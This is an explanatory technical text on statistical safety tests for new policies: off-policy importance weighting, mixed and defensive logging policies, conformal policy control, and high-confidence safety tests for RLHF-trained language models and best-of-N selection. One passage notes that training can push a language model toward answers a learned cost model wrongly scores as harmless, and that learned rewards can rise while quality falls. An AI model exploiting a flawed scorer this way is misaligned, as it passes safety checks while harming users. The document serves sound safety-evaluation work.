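Each logged step gives a residual, r + γ Q(s', a') − Q(s, a), averaged over π_e's choice of a'. For the true Q, residuals have mean zero at every state and action. Feng and colleagues multiply the residuals of pairs of logged steps, give more weight to pairs with similar states and actions, and average the results. With unlimited data covering all states and actions, this average is zero only for the true Q. Squaring each residual instead would mix errors in Q with randomness in the environment.

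To build the interval, the analyst collects every function in a chosen class whose average is below a threshold λ. The true Q meets this condition with high probability. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest starting value among these functions, widened slightly to account for simulating the starting states. The method doesn't need probabilities from π_b or multiply anything across steps.

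The guarantee requires the true Q to belong to the chosen class. Feng and colleagues ran experiments on two control tasks, with 20 runs of 50 or 100 steps and γ = 0.95, and report tight intervals that contained the true value. They built the class from ten features by default. Using fewer made the interval narrower, but they warn that it also makes the class more likely to exclude the true Q. A narrow interval may therefore mean only that the class is too small.

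With γ = 0.95 and an error level of 0.1, the paper's general formula gives a threshold λ so large that Q = 0 always passes until the log has about 31 million steps. Until then, the interval includes zero, so the lower bound adds no information when rewards are non-negative. Anyone who gets a much tighter interval from a small log should check how the software sets λ and whether the guarantee still covers that choice.

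If no function in the class passes the threshold, the class is probably wrong. Passing does not show that the class is right, because a function can fit the logged steps and still be wrong in states that only π_e would reach. A tester can enlarge the class on the search runs and see whether the bound changes. Feng and colleagues also show how to check a Q the analyst already has. If its average exceeds λ, it conflicts with the log, and their method finds the smallest correction within the class that brings the average below the threshold.

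## Choosing the candidate policy and the data so that weights stay small

State-frequency ratios and value functions avoid the product of step ratios, but they require assumptions about the environment. An analyst who can choose the candidate policy or decide how to collect the data can do without these assumptions by picking policies that keep each step ratio close to 1, so that the product of many ratios stays manageable.

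### Mixed policies

Thomas and colleagues define a *mixed policy*, which goes only part of the way from the old policy to a new one:

π_α(a | s) = α × π_e(a | s) + (1 − α) × π_b(a | s)

If π_b takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7 for any π_e. Thomas and colleagues introduced mixing to restrain the search for a candidate, but it also shrinks the weights. The ratio at each step becomes 1 − α + αρ, whose variance is α² times the variance of ρ. In the running example, the second moment per step falls from 1.36 to 1 + 0.36α².

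| α | Probability of A | Second moment, T = 20 | Second moment, T = 50 | Largest weight, T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 2.04 | 289 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 5.6 | 74 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 469 | 4.75 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Suppose the return is the share of steps on which the policy picks A, so that π_b has an expected return of 0.5. With α = 0.2, the mixed policy has an expected return of 0.56, and the truncated lower bound from 10,000 runs at T = 50 is about 0.53, which is high enough to certify an improvement over π_b. For π_e, whose expected return is 0.8, the same bound stays below 0.05.

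For small α, the second moment is roughly exp(0.36 α² T). Doubling α quadruples the exponent, and runs four times as long require half the α to keep the second moment the same.

### Several small steps

A team can therefore reach π_e in stages. In the running example it could raise the probability of A by 0.06 at a time, from 0.50 to 0.80. After each successful test it deploys the new policy, collects 10,000 test runs from it, and uses them to test the next one. At T = 50 the second moment of the weights is between 2.0 and 2.6 in all five stages. The truncated bound usually exceeds the required level at every stage, even if that level rises each time to the previous policy's true return.

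With five tests at δ = 0.05, the total error probability can reach 25%. Testing each at δ = 0.01 keeps the total to at most 5% and makes the variance term of the truncated bound about 20% larger. That increase is small compared with the effect of a second moment in the millions. The bigger drawback is usually time, because the team has to run every intermediate policy long enough to fill a new log.

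The intermediate policies may also perform badly. Suppose a run of two steps returns 1 if its two actions match and 0 otherwise, π_b nearly always picks A, and π_e nearly always picks B. Both earn almost 1, but a policy halfway between them earns only about 0.5. Choosing between π_b and π_e once, at the start of each run, would avoid this problem. But the weight of that candidate is 1 − α + αw, where w is the full product. With α = 0.2 in the running example at T = 50, this weight has a variance of about 190,000, so choosing once per run does little to help the test.

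### Searching for a candidate that will pass

The candidate with the highest estimated return is often a poor choice, since it may differ so much from π_b that no bound can certify it. Thomas and colleagues score each policy by predicting its test result. They use the search runs to calculate the lower bound the policy would get if its weighted returns had the same mean and spread in the test data, allowing for the number of test runs. If this predicted bound reaches the required level, the score is the policy's estimated return from weighted importance sampling. Otherwise, the score is the predicted bound. The search therefore favors the policy with the highest estimated return among those likely to pass, or the one predicted to come closest if there are none.

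With few runs, the search overfits and finds a policy that should pass easily according to the search runs but fails on the test runs. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, describe the extreme case, in which a search with enough freedom picks a policy that puts as much probability as possible on the logged run with the best return. The safety guarantee still holds, because the test runs are separate, but the team gets No Solution Found when a more modest candidate might have passed.

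Thomas and colleagues address this by searching only among mixed policies. A small α prevents overfitting but also limits how good the candidate can be, so they choose α by cross-validation. They split the search runs into up to 20 parts. For each α, they optimise the policy on all parts but one, score it on the part left out, repeat this for every part, and add up the scores. They then search again with the best α, using all the search runs.

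### The improvement experiments of 2015

Thomas and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a 4 × 4 gridworld with 10 steps per run, on Mountain Car, and on a marketing simulator built from a Fortune 20 company's data. They set the required level to an estimate of the first policy's performance and δ to 0.05.

With the truncated bound, cross-validation reduced the data needed for an improvement on Mountain Car from 900 runs to 400. Continuing to use it after the first improvement took much more computation and brought little benefit.

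Deploying each accepted policy and collecting new runs from it worked better than a single search and test. With 200 runs of Mountain Car and either the t-test or the bootstrap, the single search produced policies with an average normalised return of about 0.6, while the repeated version reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Thomas and colleagues attribute the gain to the later data, which came from better policies and so gave tighter bounds on still better ones. This shows the advantage of taking small steps, but their method also reused old test runs, which weakens the formal guarantee.

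The other two tasks also needed the most data with the truncated bound and the least with the bootstrap. The policies became nearly deterministic without causing instability. Conservative policy iteration, an older method with a safety proof, needed more runs to make a single policy change in the gridworld than the whole experiment covered. These results are encouraging for short runs, although the marketing curves average only ten trials. The original versions of Mountain Car and the marketing task had 20 steps per run, so the experiments provide little evidence about horizons of 50 or more.

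### Penalising the distance between policies

A search can also subtract a penalty that grows as the candidate moves away from π_b. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues use the *Rényi divergence* of order 2, which is the logarithm of the weight's second moment. They start from a lower bound that needs only a finite second moment I. For returns between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ average of wR − √( (1 − δ) I / (δn) )

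This bound is weak as a safety test. In the running example at T = 20, when every return is 1, it gives 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the truncated bound. It is more useful as a search objective, because its penalty depends on the policies' probabilities rather than on the spread of the logged weights, which is misleadingly small when the largest weights are missing from the log.

When there are many states, I is unknown. Raising the largest one-step second moment to the power T gives an upper bound, but Metelli and colleagues call this bound extremely conservative. They instead multiply the one-step second moments of the states visited in each logged run and average the products over runs. This gives exactly 1.36^T in the running example, but elsewhere it is only an estimate because it relies on the states that π_b happened to visit.

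Their algorithm uses δ to set the strength of the penalty, not as an error rate. On Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the best value was 0.4. With δ = 0.2 the weights stayed even, but the policy could not reach the optimum. With values near 1 the variance of the weights rose, and the policy was again suboptimal. A 40% error rate would be unacceptable in a safety test, and the search also tries many candidates on the same runs, so the final candidate still has to pass a test on separate data.

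The algorithm did about as well as standard methods on several control tasks, but worse on one pendulum task. Metelli and colleagues attribute the worse result to weighting whole runs, which gives no credit to good actions in a bad run.

A second version of the algorithm avoids the product. It draws the policy's parameters at random once, at the start of a run, and then acts deterministically. The weight is a single ratio of two densities for those parameters, however long the run, as in the insulin study. But the weight varies more as the number of parameters grows. If the parameters are independent and normal, moving each mean by a tenth of a standard deviation gives the weight a second moment of about 1.1 for 10 parameters and about 5 × 10²¹ for 5,000. The method therefore suits a controller with a few settings much better than it suits a neural network.

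### Adding runs of the new policy to the log

Suppose the analyst may run π_e a little. For each new run, a random draw picks π_e with probability λ and π_b otherwise. The log then comes from a mixture of the two policies over whole runs, and the correct weight has that mixture in its denominator:

P(h | π_e) / [ (1 − λ) P(h | π_b) + λ P(h | π_e) ] = w / (1 − λ + λw)

This weight cannot exceed 1/λ, however large w is. Metelli, Russo and Restelli proposed corrected weights with the same formula in 2021. The formula introduced a bias in their setting, where all the runs came from π_b, but the estimate here is unbiased because a share λ of the runs comes from π_e.

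In *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2025) give the same cap on the weights for a log that pools runs from many policies. The cap is the total number of runs divided by the number from the policy under evaluation. They also warn that the estimate may be biased if the choice of that policy depended on the pooled runs, so a safety test still needs runs that were not used in the search. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (2024) uses the established term *defensive* for a log that includes runs from the policy under evaluation.

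The variance of the weights depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose there are 9,500 runs of π_b and 500 of π_e at T = 50, and the denominator of each run's weight is its probability under the policy that produced it. The average weight then has a standard deviation of about 21, nearly all of it from the π_b runs, so the analyst would do far better to discard them. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) shows this effect for single decisions, where dropping one policy's data lowers the variance. If the denominator is instead the probability under the mixture of the two policies, with λ = 0.05, no weight exceeds 20 and the second moment is about 19.

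Mixing the policies at each step does not achieve this. If the logging policy picks A with probability 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.515 at every step, the second moment at T = 50 is still 1.3 million. Mixing at each step limits each step's ratio to 1/λ, so the weight for the whole run can still be as large as (1/λ)^T. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) mixes recent policies in this way and gets a ratio no larger than the number of policies in the mixture. That is enough for its training method, which uses the ratio for one step at a time, but not for a test on whole runs.

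Old runs can add little once the analyst has some runs of π_e. With 10,000 pooled runs and every return equal to 1, the empirical Bernstein bound at T = 50 rises from −14 million to 0.87, but the 500 runs of π_e alone give 0.98. The effective sample size, 10,000 divided by the second moment of the weights, is about 535, so the 9,500 old runs add about as much as 35 new ones. At T = 20 they add about as much as 300. The 2017 paper also shows that discarding data can reduce the variance even with pooled weights. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) relays a similar warning that pooling is not competitive when one of the sampling distributions is especially good. Pooling helps mainly when the policies are close, as in a sequence of small steps.

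The cap requires someone to run an untested policy. In the earlier example, where 58% of π_e's runs are harmful, about 290 of 500 runs would be harmful, unless the team stopped after the first harmful one. A marketing team may accept losing some clicks, but for insulin doses such runs defeat the purpose of the test.

### Designing the logging policy

An analyst who plans the data collection can also look for a third policy that makes the test precise. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, derive the ideal one. It should produce each run h with probability

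P(h | π_e) × R(h) / μ

The importance-weighted return is then R × μ/R = μ for every run, so a single run gives μ exactly. Such a policy exists if all returns are positive and the environment is deterministic. Nobody can specify it in advance, because it depends on μ and the unknown returns.

In a test of harm, the formula's ideal logging policy produces only harmful runs if the harm indicator H replaces R, and only harmless runs if 1 − H replaces it. An analyst who knew how to collect either log would have little need for the test.

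Hanna and colleagues search for a good logging policy step by step. They begin with π_e, collect a batch of runs, and raise the probability of the actions in runs with a large squared weighted return. Those are runs with high returns that the logging policy produces too rarely. In their experiments, the resulting estimates had a lower mean squared error than those from running π_e. The method is attractive when π_e is safe to run but its returns vary a lot. If π_e is unsafe, the first batch already causes the harm that the test should prevent.

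Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, point out that a data-collection policy tuned in a simulator can still give high variance in the real system. They choose the policy whose worst variance over a set of plausible environments is lowest, and report that it is less sensitive to errors in the simulator. The protection covers only the environments the user includes in the set.

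If people already consider both actions acceptable, the team can skip the search and simply make the logging policy more like the policies it expects to test. In the running example, logging with A at 0.65 instead of 0.5 lowers the second moment for π_e at T = 50 from 4.75 million to about 112. The new logging policy has to be safe too, so the team may first need to test it as a candidate.

### Conformal policy control

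Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy π_0 and a new one that may be unsafe. Instead of accepting or refusing the new policy, they restrain it. For a context x and an action a, the restrained policy is proportional to

min( π_new(a | x), β × π_0(a | x) )

A small β gives a policy close to π_0, and a large one gives the new policy. The method sets β from the safe policy's data:

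1. Begin with a β so small that the policy is almost π_0.
2. Weight each logged loss by the ratio of the restrained policy's probability to the logging policy's. Add one imaginary case with the largest possible loss B and the largest possible weight, and take the weighted average.
3. Raise β for as long as this average stays within the user's limit, and keep the last value that does.
4. To act, draw an action from the new policy and keep it with probability min(1, β π_0/π_new). Otherwise draw again.

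Including the imaginary case makes sparse data count against the new policy. In the running example with T = 20, if a whole run is treated as one action and β is 50, the largest weight after rescaling is 77 instead of 12,089. If the log contains no harm, the average falls to 1% after about 7,600 runs.

This method works only if the system can generate a whole run before any of it takes effect, as when designing a molecule. A controller that has already given a dose cannot redraw the run, so it would have to apply the limit at every step, and the product of the ratios could still grow with the horizon.

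The guarantee concerns an average. If π_0 is within the limit and the policies give positive probability to the same actions, then the expected loss is at most

limit + max(limit, B − limit) × ε

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one data point were replaced. With a limit of 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.24. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too costly to compute when the data come from many rounds. Prinster and colleagues approximate them, so the theorem does not strictly cover the method they ran.

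A Seldonian guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. Suppose the limit on harm is 10%, and a procedure returns a harmless policy for half of all possible logs and a policy with 20% harm for the other half. Its average harm is 10%, which satisfies the conformal guarantee without the ε term, but half the time it returns a policy that exceeds the limit. Suppose instead that a Seldonian algorithm returns a policy with 10% harm for 95% of logs and one that always does harm for the rest. It meets its guarantee at δ = 0.05, but its average harm is 14.5%. As Prinster and colleagues say, neither guarantee is always stronger. An analyst who wants a Seldonian guarantee can choose β on the search runs and then test the restrained policy on separate runs with a guaranteed bound.

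Three of their experiments use policy control. In the first, a program chose which records to learn from in three regression datasets, and the method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the limit of 20%. The program's prediction errors still fell, in some cases below those of the uncontrolled version. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic stand-in for biomolecular design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With control, the infeasible share followed the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In the third, a two-dimensional optimisation task with a limit of 40%, violations stayed well below the limit and the results were at least comparable to those without control. A fourth experiment, on false claims in medical answers, tests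 a related method that filters claims rather than restraining a policy.

In these experiments a violation wasted a trial but injured no one, and the limits were at least 20%. The results support using the method to explore more efficiently, but they don't show how well it would enforce a 1% limit when the new policy differs greatly from the safe one.

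## Testing language models: reweight old outputs or generate new ones

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is a policy, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. An answer of 1,000 tokens is a run with a horizon of 1,000. A team with many stored answers from its old model could in principle reweight them to test a new one, but this is practical only if the two models are almost identical.

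### How many old answers it would take

Suppose KL(π_e, π_b) averages 0.01 per token. This is a small difference, about the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to L = 10, and the exp(L) rule then requires about 22,000 answers. At 0.02 per token, equivalent to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, L is 20 and the rule requires about 500 million answers.

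The sum doesn't require the tokens to be independent, but the average must be taken over text that the *new* model writes. Training often provides L. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, like much work on language models, penalises the KL divergence of the trained model from a reference model over whole answers. That divergence is L if the reference model wrote the stored answers. The 22,000 answers are a total over all prompts, because both models receive prompts from the same source and the prompts' probabilities cancel in the weights.

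The estimate also makes several assumptions that may not hold:

- The log weight stays close to L. When the differences per token are small and roughly independent, it varies by about √(2L), or 4.5 at L = 10. The critical range then runs from about 250 answers to 1.9 million.
- All answers have about 1,000 tokens. If lengths vary, the longest answers have the most uneven weights.
- The old model could have written everything the new one writes. Many systems never sample tokens below some probability cut-off, which breaks the support condition.
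- The outcome is not rare, and a typical error matters more than the worst case. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) ties the worst-case mean squared error for bounded outcomes to the second moment of the weight. With small differences of 0.01 per token, the second moment is about 1.02^1,000, or 400 million.

The variance-reduction methods from earlier sections don't help much with language models. The score usually comes at the end of the answer, so per-decision weighting keeps every ratio. Since the state contains all the earlier text, each history is a distinct state, and state-frequency ratios equal the full product of ratios.

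### Generating fresh answers

Trying out a new dosing policy means giving patients its doses, but a language model can write answers that only the tester sees. If the team has stored prompts and a program that scores answers, it can have the new model answer the prompts and average the scores. Every importance weight is then 1. With scores between 0 and 1, 10,000 fresh answers give a Chernoff–Hoeffding margin of 0.012 at δ = 0.05, however long the answers are.

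*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds a Seldonian algorithm, HC-RLHF, for this setting. In the standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that this second model scores highly. HC-RLHF learns two such scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost C for harmfulness. The cost model treats the probability that people judge answer y_1 to be more harmful than answer y_2 as

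1 / (1 + exp( −[ C(x, y_1) − C(x, y_2) ] ))

where x is the prompt. The user sets a limit τ on the new model's mean cost. The algorithm then applies the two-part test to the stored prompts. While training on the first part, it keeps a pessimistic estimate of the mean cost below τ, adding a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to make the model more likely to pass. On the second part, it computes a t-test upper bound on the mean cost, and the model passes if that bound is at most τ.

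The main experiments used δ = 0.1 and 4,000 data points in the safety test, so the margin was only about 0.02 standard deviations of the cost. An appendix replaces the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires costs with known limits.

### Where the tested answers come from

The description of HC-RLHF leaves implicit the step in which the candidate model answers the test prompts. It defines the data as prompts and the constraint as the mean cost of answers drawn from the candidate. But the pseudocode loops over pairs of prompts and answers in the test data and never generates an answer. The proof treats each pair's cost as an unbiased estimate of the candidate's mean cost, which is true only if the candidate generated the answer.

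The test therefore needs a new answer from the candidate model to each test prompt. Scoring stored answers from an older model would measure that model's mean cost and give the same result for every candidate. The pseudocode also compares the bound with 0 instead of τ, so with τ = −9, a model with an upper bound of −1 would wrongly pass.

### What the experiments found

The experiments used three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To measure the error rate, the team trained the smallest one 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 data points, with τ = 0. All 30 candidates passed the test and met the limit on a large held-out set. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a true error rate of up to 9.5%, just below the 10% that δ allows. Since no candidate was unsafe, the experiment doesn't show whether the test would have caught one.

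A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that uses the same kind of constraint but has no safety test. Both met the limit at τ = 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met it at −9 and −12. Each setting had only one training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

The results so far measure harm with the learned cost model. In a separate comparison, the language model GPT-4o mini rated the answers that the two methods' versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer as less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

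### What the cost model has to get right

Generating new answers removes the need for importance weights, but the guarantee now covers the learned cost. If the cost model is wrong, a harmful language model can pass the test no matter how many answers the tester generates. Training increases this risk because it pushes the candidate towards answers with a low learned cost, including any harmful ones that the cost model scores too low. The HC-RLHF paper describes the same problem for learned rewards, which can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls.

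Another difficulty is that the cost model's formula depends only on the difference between two costs. Adding 5 to every answer's cost would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine which cost separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF drops these terms, so a limit of τ = 0 has no fixed meaning until someone checks it against human judgments of individual answers.

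A model can also satisfy a limit on the mean while a small share of its answers are harmful. If 95% of answers have a cost of −10 and 5% have a cost of 15, the mean is −8.75, which satisfies a limit of −7. A tester who cares about the share of harmful answers should instead bound the share whose cost exceeds a threshold. If none of 4,000 fresh answers exceeds it, the upper bound on that share at δ = 0.05 is about 0.075%.

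That bound still relies on the cost model. Without it, people would have to read randomly chosen answers themselves. A 1% limit would again require 299 answers, all harmless, and a 0.1% limit would require about 3,000. An automatic score saves this labour only to the extent that the tester already has evidence about its errors. Either way, the test prompts must resemble those in deployment, where users may rephrase harmful requests until one works.

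### When fresh answers are not enough

Some outcomes depend on what a person does after reading the answer, such as whether a customer buys something or a patient follows the advice. The new model can write a new answer to a logged prompt, but the log contains only the user's reaction to the old answer. In a longer conversation, the user's next message also depends on the answer. A simulated user can supply the missing reactions, but the test's accuracy then depends on how closely the simulated user matches real ones.

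Agents that carry out long tasks raise the same problem. If an agent works in a sandbox that the team can reset, the new model can attempt the task again. But if the old agent negotiated with a supplier by email, nobody knows how the supplier would have replied to a different message. Reweighting the log is possible in principle, since the supplier's replies are part of the environment and their probabilities cancel from the weight. But a task with 20 messages of 500 tokens has a horizon of 10,000, and at 0.01 per token, exp(L) is about 10^43. So the team would have to rely on a simulator, on people who approve each action before it takes effect, or on a low-stakes trial.

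### Best-of-N selection from logged data

Reweighting becomes practical again if the new policy only selects among the old model's answers. In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to evaluate this policy from a log with one answer and one observed outcome per prompt. One of its examples is a car manufacturer that uses customer feedback to improve an in-car assistant built on another company's model.

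Let F be the probability that a new answer from the old model scores below the logged one. If ties are negligible, the logged answer wins when all N − 1 competitors score lower, so its importance weight is

w = N × F^(N−1)

The weight depends on the answer's rank, not its length, and never exceeds N. For N = 8, the median answer has weight 0.06 and the best possible answer has weight 8. The second moment is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. The tester estimates the rank by drawing more answers to the same prompt, which requires no access to the model's token probabilities. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that their estimated weight is unbiased if there are at least N − 1 extra answers, and that it stays between 0 and N.

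They combine these weights with a model of the outcomes in a doubly robust estimate. Their *Safe Improvement* rule computes lower bounds on the improvement for several values of N at once and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it keeps N = 1, which is the old model. They prove that the chosen policy is at least as good as the old one with probability at least 1 − α − o(1), where α is the error level. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as the log grows, but the theorem does not bound its size for any particular log, so the guarantee is only asymptotic.

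The experiments show that this matters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the log had 3,973 prompts. At N = 256 the effective sample size was only about 25, and the nominal 95% intervals from the doubly robust estimate contained the true value in 75% to 90% of repetitions, depending on the models. With one model and a poor scoring program, N = 1 was the best choice, so any larger N did harm:

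| Rule, with α = 0.05 | Doubly robust estimate | Plain weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimated value | 73% harmful choices | 77% |
| Safe Improvement | 14% | 1% |

The 14% is well above the nominal 5%, although the average loss was only 0.19 percentage points of accuracy. The plain estimate probably made fewer harmful choices for the same reason that the t-test was conservative on skewed data, but it also missed more real improvements. With a good scoring program and the same model, Safe Improvement gained 2.2 points with the doubly robust estimate and 0.4 with the plain one.

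For a guarantee at a finite sample size, a tester can apply the earlier bounds to the plain weighted outcomes, which are independent across prompts and lie between 0 and N if the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. With 4,000 prompts, accurate ranks and every outcome equal to 1, the empirical Bernstein margin is just under 0.1 at N = 8 but above 1 at N = 256. The tester has to choose N using separate data. None of this applies to a retrained model, because its answers need not be a selection from the old model's.

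### How training methods handle the product

Training language models with reinforcement learning involves the same product of ratios. The system generates a large batch of answers and uses it for several updates, so after the first update the answers come from a slightly older policy. Training methods change the ratios to keep them from becoming extreme.

Two common methods, PPO and GRPO, multiply each token's contribution to the update by that token's own ratio. They clip the ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.27, and a token stops contributing once its ratio leaves the range in the direction the update would push it. Each ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for how likely each policy was to write the text before it. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) notes that the resulting bias grows as the policies move apart and can destabilise training.

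Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, use one ratio for the whole answer, but take its T-th root:

s = w^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the step ratios. Zheng and colleagues explain that without the root, a few tokens could change the ratio dramatically, and answers of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. They clipped s to the range 0.9997 to 1.0004, which for a 1,000-token answer corresponds to a full weight between about 0.74 and 1.49. Their method, GSPO, clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model still learned faster. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) reports measurements from GRPO training that support using the root, since the full product became very large as answers got longer.

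Several methods modify this idea. GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, so *HISPO* (2026) works with segments of an answer instead. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses how training changes answer length. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses setting every ratio to 1. This removes the variance that large ratios cause but leaves a bias that grows with the distance between the policies.

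Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, return to the product of ratios up to the current token, as in per-decision weighting. They prove that this gives an unbiased update if each token's *advantage*, a measure of how good the choice was, depends only on the text so far. But they give every token the same advantage, based on the score of the finished answer, so the proof doesn't cover the method they ran. They also clip the product to a range that widens with the square root of the token's position, to match the spread they measured in the log ratios.

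On four mathematics competitions, their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.5% for GSPO and 54.6% for GRPO. With a fixed clipping range it averaged 55.7%, so nearly all of the gain over GSPO came from their clipping method rather than the choice of ratio.

Full products are easier to manage in training than in a safety test because the policies are closer together. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, up to 20% of late tokens had a product outside the range 0.5 to 5. If the log ratios were roughly normal, L would be near 0.2. Ten updates of the same size in the same direction would multiply L by about 100.

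### Why a training ratio cannot go into a safety test

Importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate because each weight is the exact ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the whole run. The changes to the weights that help training make them differ from this ratio, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

In the running example at T = 50, the return is again the share of A's, so the true value is 0.5 for π_b and 0.8 for π_e. Weighting each run's return by s gives an average of about 0.41. Dividing that by the average of s, as in weighted importance sampling, gives 0.507. Taking the root shrinks the correction so much that the test in effect evaluates the old policy again. This error is dangerous when the test estimates harm. If runs with 40 or more A's are harmful, 58% of π_e's runs do harm, but the estimate, the average of sH, is below 0.002%.

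Clipping each ratio from both sides can make the estimate too high instead of too low. Clipping to a range of 0.8 to 1.27, unlike the one-sided clipping described earlier, also raises B's ratio from 0.4 to 0.8, and the mean ratio becomes 1.035. Over 50 steps, the mean of the product is about 5.6 instead of 1, so even a lower bound could be far too high.

Such errors can be tolerated in training because each update only has to improve the model, and the updated model generates the next batch. In a safety test, a single decision depends on the estimate, so its error must be limited.

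Even accurate training records may not be precise enough for a test. Zheng and colleagues report that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and they argue that GSPO tolerates this. Taking the root keeps the error in s small. If every recorded step ratio is 0.1% too high, s is also 0.1% too high, but the full weight of a 1,000-token answer is about 2.7 times its correct value.

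A team that has stored the unclipped s and the length T of each answer can recover the exact weight as s^T, if the probabilities are accurate. It can then apply a guaranteed bound to the weighted scores, applying any truncation to the whole product s^T.
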